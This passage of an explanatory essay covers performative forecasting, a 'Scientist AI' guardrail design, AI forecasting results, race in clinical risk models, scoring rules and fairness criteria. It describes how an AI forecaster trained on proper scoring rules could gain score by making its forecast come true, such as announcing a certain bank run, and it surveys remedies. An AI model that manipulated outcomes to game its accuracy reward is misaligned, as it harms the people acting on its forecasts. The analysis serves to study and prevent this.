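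The estimate itself can also be uncertain. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 90% probability to the patch being routine, with a 0.05% risk of an outage, and a 10% probability to an old program depending on the flawed code, which would make the risk 5%. The average risk is about 0.55%, which passes a 1% threshold. A hospital that wanted protection against the worse possibility would use the 5% figure and block the patch. More data might settle which possibility is true, but until then the hospital has to choose how cautious to be.

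Finally, the guardrail estimates only the harms that someone has specified. If a hospital asks about outages but not about leaks of patient data, the guardrail will not estimate the risk of a leak. The choice of questions also affects training, because the Predictor's accuracy is an average over many questions. The 2026 paper requires developers to give enough weight to questions about harm. Otherwise a Predictor could score well overall by being right about everything else, much as model A did in the four-patient example.

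### Forecasts that change the outcome

Like the birth calculator, an AI forecaster may change the events it predicts, and one trained for accuracy could improve its score by doing so.

Developers often train forecasters with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it considers true. This is guaranteed only if the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied what happens when the forecaster can influence the event.

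Suppose investors read a forecast of whether a start-up will survive the year, and its true chance of surviving is 56% plus a fifth of whatever the forecast says. A forecast of 70% is *self-consistent*, because publishing it makes the chance 56% + 14% = 70%. No other forecast is. But it doesn't get the best score. If the forecast is *p* and the resulting chance is *q*, then

expected squared error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

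The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. A forecaster can accept a small increase in the second term to get a larger reduction in the first.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of survival | Unpredictability | Penalty for misstatement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
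| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2045 | 0.0028 | 0.2073 |

The best-scoring forecast is 76.7%, which overstates the start-up's chances by more than 5 percentage points.

The problem gets worse when several forecasts are self-consistent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of *p*, the chance of a run is

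*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the true chance equal the forecast, so all three are self-consistent. The table gives their expected squared errors and those of two forecasts that aren't self-consistent.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
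| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI system rewarded only for low squared error would score best by announcing that a bank run is certain, because the announcement would make one almost certain. The system wouldn't need a goal of harming the bank, since a near-certain run is easier to predict than a doubtful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives its best score to a forecast that isn't self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match the true chance of the event once the forecast is made. This can happen even when only one self-consistent forecast exists. If the effect of forecasts on events varies smoothly and randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The error is limited when forecasts have little influence. For example, under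 squared-error scoring with two possible outcomes, if a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 10 points.

### Ways to remove the incentive

One remedy is a different scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a theoretical setting where the user can audit the forecaster. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But under these rules, accuracy can matter exponentially more for a probability near two thirds than for one near a half, so a model trained on them might forecast badly near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error entirely.

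Developers can instead change what training optimises. In repeated retraining, they publish a forecast, observe the results, and fit the next forecast to those results as if they were fixed. For the start-up, a first forecast of 50% produces a 66% chance of survival. Forecasting 66% then produces 69.2%, and later forecasts approach 70%. This method removes the reward for influencing events, but the forecasts can still settle on a bad outcome. In the bank example, a first forecast just below 60% eventually leads to 10%, while one just above 60% leads to 90%, so what happens to the bank could depend on an arbitrary first forecast.

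A third approach is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests having the AI predict as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world. This removes any advantage the AI could gain by influencing events, but the forecast then describes a world in which readers don't have it. Once they do, the bank's real risk may be quite different.

The 2026 design handles this more directly. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and no later result feeds back into that round of training. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent forecast to publish. If several exist, it chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none exists, it can publish the forecast that comes closest. For the bank, it would publish 10%.

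Almost everyone would agree with that choice, but choosing between election forecasts would be harder. If forecasts of 40% and 60% for the same candidate were both self-consistent, the choice of which to publish could decide who wins. The 2025 paper proposes withholding forecasts that would sway an election. Somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are unacceptable, because withholding every influential forecast would also withhold useful warnings.

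### How well AI systems forecast

The question has become practical because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

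Direct contests give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, with two others in the top five. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

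A guardrail, however, has the harder task of estimating how likely harm is if the agent takes a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts like this first among the field's remaining challenges. They are difficult to check because only one of the possible actions ever happens.

Risk estimates for rare harms are also difficult to check because it takes many cases to reveal an error. If a guardrail estimates a 0.1% risk of harm for each of 1,000 actions, we should expect one harm. But if the true risk were three times as high, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no more than one. Testing whether a system can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk would take many thousands of comparable cases, and we couldn't wait for that many if the harm were a catastrophe.

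These forecasting results also don't show that Scientist AI would work. Cassi's system, for example, combines existing language models, whereas the 2026 paper calls for a Predictor that doesn't start from one. The paper argues that such a Predictor could match a language model's abilities, but this has not yet been shown.

### The case for keeping values separate

Separating prediction from choice still requires value judgments, but supporters can argue that it puts them where people can see and change them. Bengio and colleagues want every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. The hospital would write down its definition of harm and set its threshold as a number. If managers decided that the guardrail was blocking too many patches, they could check its records to see which decisions a 1% threshold would have changed, then adopt that threshold the same day without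 retraining anything.

Neither the reward models nor the medical equations allow this. Someone who dislikes how a reward model balances kindness against honesty can't find a single number that sets the balance, because it is spread through the model's scores. Switching to the race-free kidney equation affected every decision based on eGFR at once. A system with a separate threshold for each decision could avoid that.

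Separation also makes disagreements easier to resolve. If two people disagree about whether to install the patch, they can check whether the dispute is over the 0.4% estimate or over how bad an outage would be. Evidence can help resolve the first dispute, but whoever has the authority to decide has to settle the second. Some philosophers doubt that even the 0.4% estimate can be free of values, but the two questions are still easier to discuss separately.

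The harder objections are practical. Companies want agents that carry out tasks, and a Predictor only answers questions. According to a summary of a 2026 interview by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same Predictor can become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics, according to the same summary, doubt the approach would be so sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, so those agents need their own safety argument. *AI Safety* recommends using the Predictor alongside independent checks and operational controls, which would still offer some protection if the Predictor's estimates were wrong.

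Visible thresholds are also easy to loosen. A company losing customers to a faster competitor could raise its threshold from 0.1% to 1% as quickly as a regulator could lower it. Outsiders would notice only if the company had to publish the threshold.

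## When the most accurate model gives the best decisions

Keeping predictions separate from values is worthwhile only if better predictions lead to better decisions. According to decision theory, extra information never lowers the expected utility of a decision if the decision-maker knows the correct probabilities and weighs the outcomes properly. The statistician I. J. Good analysed this principle in 1967. *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2023) applied it to race and concluded that patients of all races benefit when doctors use race along with everything else they know.

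### Why more information can't hurt

Suppose that treating a patient with risk *r* gains *r* − *t* on average, where *t* is the threshold, and that leaving the patient untreated gains nothing. The best decision is then worth *r* − *t* or 0, whichever is larger. Now suppose a group of patients look alike until the doctor learns one more fact *z*, which divides them into subgroups with risks *r*<sub>*z*</sub>. Writing E for the average over the subgroups,

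E[max(*r*<sub>*z*</sub> − *t*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*r*<sub>*z*</sub>] − *t*, 0).

On the left, the doctor picks the better option for each subgroup, and on the right, one option for everyone. A doctor who knows *z* could still give everyone the same treatment, so choosing separately can't do worse.

In the statin example from the section on risk scores, using race helps the Black men, who would otherwise miss a useful drug, and changes nothing for the White men. But if the White men's risk were 7.3% instead of 6.5%, the average risk would be 7.64%, above the 7.5% threshold, and everyone would get a statin. Using race would then spare the White men a drug that leaves each of them 0.2 points worse off.

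The 2022 working paper of the same name also gives the size of the gain, which is the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by the average benefit to those patients. Both numbers were small for the three risk calculators described earlier.

The theorem compares a model with the same model plus another input. It doesn't imply that the model with the lower error is always better. In the four-patient example, model A was more accurate than model B, but each could distinguish patients that the other couldn't. Neither had all of the other's information, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The better choice depended on the threshold.

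### Prevention first, treatment second

Critics of race adjustment often point out that racism causes many of the differences the equations pick up. Manski and colleagues respond with a two-period model. In the first period, society can lower a group's later risk at a cost *C*, for example through environmental rules or a stronger safety net. It should do so if patients' expected utility with prevention, minus *C*, is higher than their expected utility without it. In the second period, a doctor sees a patient with whatever risk remains, and still does best by using every available predictor. As Manski told The Daily Northwestern in *Institute of Policy Research colloquium examines race in clinical prediction* (2024), "you should still do the best thing possible for that patient."

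The working paper gives the example of a patient with type 1 diabetes whose insurance covers only an older form of insulin. The doctor is right to prescribe the older drug because the patient can afford to keep taking it. The doctor can separately campaign for better cover.

This argument assumes that the two periods are separate. If using race in the clinic leads people to think racial gaps are innate, it could weaken support for prevention, and the next generation would have higher risks. The model omits this effect and nobody has measured it, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the argument.

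### Briggs and Pierson

The economist Andrew Briggs (2022), in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, was answering an earlier commentary by Manski that made the same case. Briggs accepted that it is hard to refute the claim that the best decisions use every predictor, but made three objections:

- race is a stand-in for other causes, which are more often social than biological
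- bias can affect how people record and use race
- even the appearance of bias may justify leaving race out, especially if using it could widen disparities

The first objection doesn't affect the theorem, because a stand-in can still carry information. Manski told The EDU Ledger that what matters is whether race has predictive power (*A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*). The second objection is stronger, since biased records can make the probabilities wrong. The third identifies a harm that the calculation leaves out. If patients trust their doctors less because an equation uses race, that loss should be counted in the utilities, and it could easily outweigh gains as small as those from the risk calculators. The surveys described earlier suggest that most patients don't object, particularly when a doctor explains the reason.

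In *Accuracy and Equity in Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pierson (2024) mostly agrees with Manski's conclusion, though without addressing Manski's paper directly. When Pierson's mother had breast cancer, her doctors tested her for dangerous mutations partly because she was Ashkenazi Jewish, which made her ten times as likely to carry them. Ancestry was an imperfect proxy, but Pierson thinks the test may have saved her mother's life. Pierson wants better data and, until they exist, the most accurate predictions that current data allow. Developers should also check whether underdiagnosis has distorted the outcome their model is trained to predict, and whether the patients in their data resemble those the model will serve.

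Including race in a model can even correct for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. A recorded family history of the disease was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer for White participants but made no difference for Black participants, probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete. A model without race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the half predicted to be at higher risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

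The C statistic rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so race might have seemed unimportant by that measure alone. The study didn't estimate how many people would benefit from the change in screening.

### Where the conditions failed

The theorem requires four conditions, and the claim that nobody loses requires a fifth. In the earlier cases, most conflicts between accuracy and good decisions arise because at least one of these conditions fails.

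| Condition | Cases that broke it |
|---|---|
| The probabilities are correct | Old heart equations, birth calculator, overconfident language models |
| The target is what matters | Health programme score, lung norms, reward models |
| The threshold reflects the true stakes | Statins, cut-offs for attempting labour, benchmarks that reward guessing |
| Acting on a prediction doesn't change whether it is true | Bank-run forecast, possibly the birth calculator |
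| Treating one person takes nothing from another | Kidney waiting list, health programme places |

**Correct probabilities.** An extra input can do harm if the model gives it the wrong weight. The old birth calculator gave a Hispanic woman a 50% chance of success when it gave a similar White woman 67%, but unadjusted national figures suggest the Hispanic woman's chance was about 64%. Leaving ethnicity out would probably have brought her estimate much closer to the truth and correctly placed her above a 60% cut-off. Manski and colleagues add that their analysis applies directly only if the clinic assigns race the same way as the study behind the equation.

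More information about the wrong target can make decisions worse. A health programme score that used bills as a proxy for illness and predicted them perfectly would have ranked a Black patient below an equally ill White patient with a higher bill. A cruder score that predicted the same bill for both would have ranked them equally. Manski and colleagues explicitly assume that the predicted outcome isn't a proxy of this kind.

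**The right threshold.** The proof assumes that the doctor picks the better option at each level of risk. A doctor who uses the wrong threshold doesn't do this, and a more accurate score can then lead to worse choices. PREVENT probably would have led to worse choices if doctors had kept the old statin threshold. When patients want different things, as women deciding whether to attempt labour do, a single threshold is also wrong for some of them.

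**The proof requires that the model's predictions not change the risk.** Paulus and Kent describe how this could fail in intensive care. A model trained on data from hospitals that withdraw treatment early will predict more deaths among patients like theirs. If doctors elsewhere then withdraw treatment from similar patients, the deaths will seem to confirm the prediction.

When treatment is scarce, better information can't lower the total benefit if the person allocating it wants to maximise that total. But better information can move a particular patient down the list. The claim that patients of every race gain therefore applies to statins, which patients don't compete for, but not to donor kidneys.

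### The thresholds inside an accuracy score

Real models lose information, so developers have to choose which errors matter most. A single accuracy score makes that choice for them. To see how, let a needless treatment cost *t* and a missed case cost 1 − *t*, which is the ratio of costs that a threshold of *t* implies. A model gives someone a risk of *q*. If the person has the disease, every doctor with a threshold above *q* misses it. If not, every doctor with a threshold below *q* treats needlessly. Adding up these losses over all thresholds, with a weight of 2 on each, gives

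disease: 2∫<sub>*q*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

no disease: 2∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*q*</sup> *t* d*t* = *q*<sup>2</sup>.

These are the squared errors. Mean squared error is therefore twice the average decision loss over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with each threshold counting equally. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, state the result in this form. (Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, leave out the factor of 2, which their own table of costs requires.)

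The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. The rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight for log loss at a threshold *t* as 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which is 4 at 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%. Log loss therefore suits decisions with very unequal stakes better than squared error does.

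This explains why model A beat model B on accuracy. A leads to some wrong decisions at thresholds between 4% and 14%, and B does at thresholds between 60% and 80%. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so B's wider band makes its error four times A's. Log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, which reduces B's excess loss to 1.5 times A's. B is still the better choice for a doctor with a 10% threshold, even though A scores better on both measures.

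Other common measures weight thresholds in stranger ways. The share of correct yes-or-no answers reflects only one threshold, 50%, at which both kinds of error are equally bad. For a calibrated model, the C statistic averages over thresholds, weighting each by how often the model gives that score, so the weight on a missed cancer depends on the model being evaluated. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of those at the two main machine-learning venues reported the share of correct answers, and few papers used a proper scoring rule.

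Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over plausible thresholds. If doctors' thresholds for a treatment all lie between 5% and 20%, model B gets a perfect score for its decisions over that range because it sorts every patient correctly at those thresholds. Someone still has to choose the range, but that choice is easier to discuss than the weights implicit in a C statistic.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

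One response to unequal results is to require a model to treat groups equally. But there are several ways to define this, and they can conflict even when the data are perfect. Adibi and Sadatsafavi apply three standard criteria to lung scores:

- *independence*: scores have the same distribution in every group
- *sufficiency*: people with the same score have the same risk of the outcome, whatever their group
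- *separation*: among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group

Race-specific lung norms meet independence, because they compare each person with others of the same race. They fail sufficiency, because a Black person has a higher risk of death than a White person with the same score. The averaged norm comes close to meeting sufficiency but fails independence, because Black people get lower scores on average even though the equation doesn't take race as an input.

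When the groups' death rates differ, no norm can give both groups the same distribution of scores and also make each score carry the same risk in both. A group's death rate is the average of the risks that go with its members' scores, so meeting both criteria would make the death rates equal.

The right criterion depends on the decision. A doctor wants a given score to indicate the same risk for every patient, which favours the averaged norm. An employer who turns away applicants below a fixed score would reject more Black applicants under that norm. No single equation can satisfy both the doctor and the job applicant, but using different norms for different purposes might.

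Sufficiency also conflicts with separation. In a numerical example from Paulus and Kent, a test detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 80% of people without the disease. In a group where 20% have the disease, half of those who test positive are ill. In a group where 30% have it, 63% of those who test positive are ill. For a positive result to mean a 50% chance of disease in both groups, and a negative result about a 6% chance, the test would have to wrongly flag 39% of healthy people in the second group instead of 20%.

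Meeting one of these criteria doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The new version came closer to detecting the same share of infections in Black and other children. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. Yet average expected utility fell only slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

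The researchers' figures don't fully support their conclusion that fairer predictions didn't produce fairer outcomes. The gap in expected utility between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. They report this change as not significant, although it is three times its standard deviation. They also based the utilities on what insurers and patients would pay, so the child's discomfort hardly counts.

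### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can supply the facts and leave the values to someone else. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot, because scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence can never make certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

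Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let each user decide what to do. People use the same hypothesis in many choices, so no single standard of acceptance could suit all of those choices. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

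In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that values also matter at earlier stages. Douglas's main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Before anyone could calculate a probability, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous tissue samples showed tumours. Counting more of these samples as tumours made needless regulation more likely, while counting fewer made harm to the public more likely.

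Rudner's argument applies to any system that must give a yes or no. A patient can't be 60% eligible for the kidney waiting list, so somebody has to decide which mistake to risk. Jeffrey's proposal works well where the output is a probability and the user can choose the threshold. For example, a woman considering labour after a caesarean is better off with a calibrated estimate of 60% than with a hospital's decision based on a 63% cut-off.

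But models A and B are a problem for Jeffrey's view. Both give calibrated probabilities, and a developer who can offer only one of them can't choose well without knowing which decisions people will make with it. The lung norms are a bigger problem, because the target is a healthy volume that nobody can observe. The health programme's developer had to choose whether to predict cost or illness before there was any probability to report.

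These cases support Douglas's view that values play a role before the final decision, but they don't justify adjusting a prediction until people like the result. In later work Douglas argued that values can legitimately help decide how much evidence to demand, but can't be treated as evidence themselves. The kidney task force respected this distinction. It chose an equation partly for its consequences, but the published tests still showed how far the estimates were from measured kidney function. Jeffrey's division of labour remains a good aim for the last step, provided that developers also explain how they chose the target, the data and the measure of error.

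### Three ways to specify an objective

A developer can train a model to give accurate probabilities and let users set their own thresholds, as in the Scientist AI proposal. This works only if the model predicts something that matters to the users, its probabilities are reliable at every threshold they might choose, and they can say how they weigh the outcomes. It is the best starting point for a general-purpose system because the developer doesn't have to know each later use.

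This approach fails when a request has no clear event to predict. For example, a letter to an insurer isn't true or false, and its quality depends on whose interests it should serve. A general-purpose agent may also cause a harm that nobody thought to have the model predict.

A developer who knows which decision a model will inform can use *decision-focused* training, which counts only the errors that affect that decision. This would gain nothing if the model's probabilities were already perfect, but a limited model can't be right everywhere, and this method makes it right where the decision depends on it. But a developer who chose model B for doctors with a 10% threshold would have the wrong model if a hospital later used it with a 65% threshold.

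In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) looks for a compromise when a developer can list several plausible groups of users but doesn't know which will use the model. Suppose one group's thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and another's between 75% and 100%. Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2. Sharma's method, with the same total weight, gives 1.75 to the first range, 3.5 to the second and 1 to the gap between them. It guarantees that neither group's avoidable decision loss is more than 8/7 times the model's avoidable training loss. Under squared error, the guaranteed limit is twice the avoidable training loss.

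In Sharma's simulations, the new method's better guarantee didn't lead to clearly better decisions. When the model's form matched the data, training with ordinary log loss gave the lowest average loss for the worst-off group of users. When it didn't match, the new method beat log loss by about 4% but did no better than squared error. The tests used only simple models and artificial data. The method also requires a list of likely thresholds, which the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't have, and its guarantee doesn't cover a single exact cut-off such as 7.5%.

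Reward models take the idea furthest because they train a system directly on people's approval. No one has to state a threshold or a utility, but the ratings combine what raters believe about the facts with what they want.

A developer can require equal rates of treatment or error across groups. This requires reliable group labels, outcomes measured equally well in each group, and agreement on which criterion to use. Even then, it can hurt the people it is meant to help. In the lung cancer data that Coots and colleagues examined, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people had a risk above the 2% threshold for a scan. Screening 62% of every group would raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lower it to about 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. Some Black people would then miss scans likely to help them, and some Asian and Hispanic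 people would have scans likely to do them more harm than good.

Manski and colleagues make a similar point with two groups that need different doses of a drug. When each group gets its best dose, Black patients' health is 8 and White patients' is 10. Giving everyone the same dose closes the gap but lowers both groups to 7.75. Someone who objects strongly enough to inequality might still prefer the common dose, but should say how much health it is worth giving up to close the gap.

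These examples assume that the risk estimates and thresholds are right. When they aren't, a large gap between groups is a useful warning, as it was with the cost score. A constraint is also easier to defend for scarce goods, since people disagree about who should get them even when the predictions are accurate. But a general-purpose model may both advise patients and screen job applicants. Sufficiency suits the first task and independence may suit the second, so no constraint that its developer builds in during training will be right for both.
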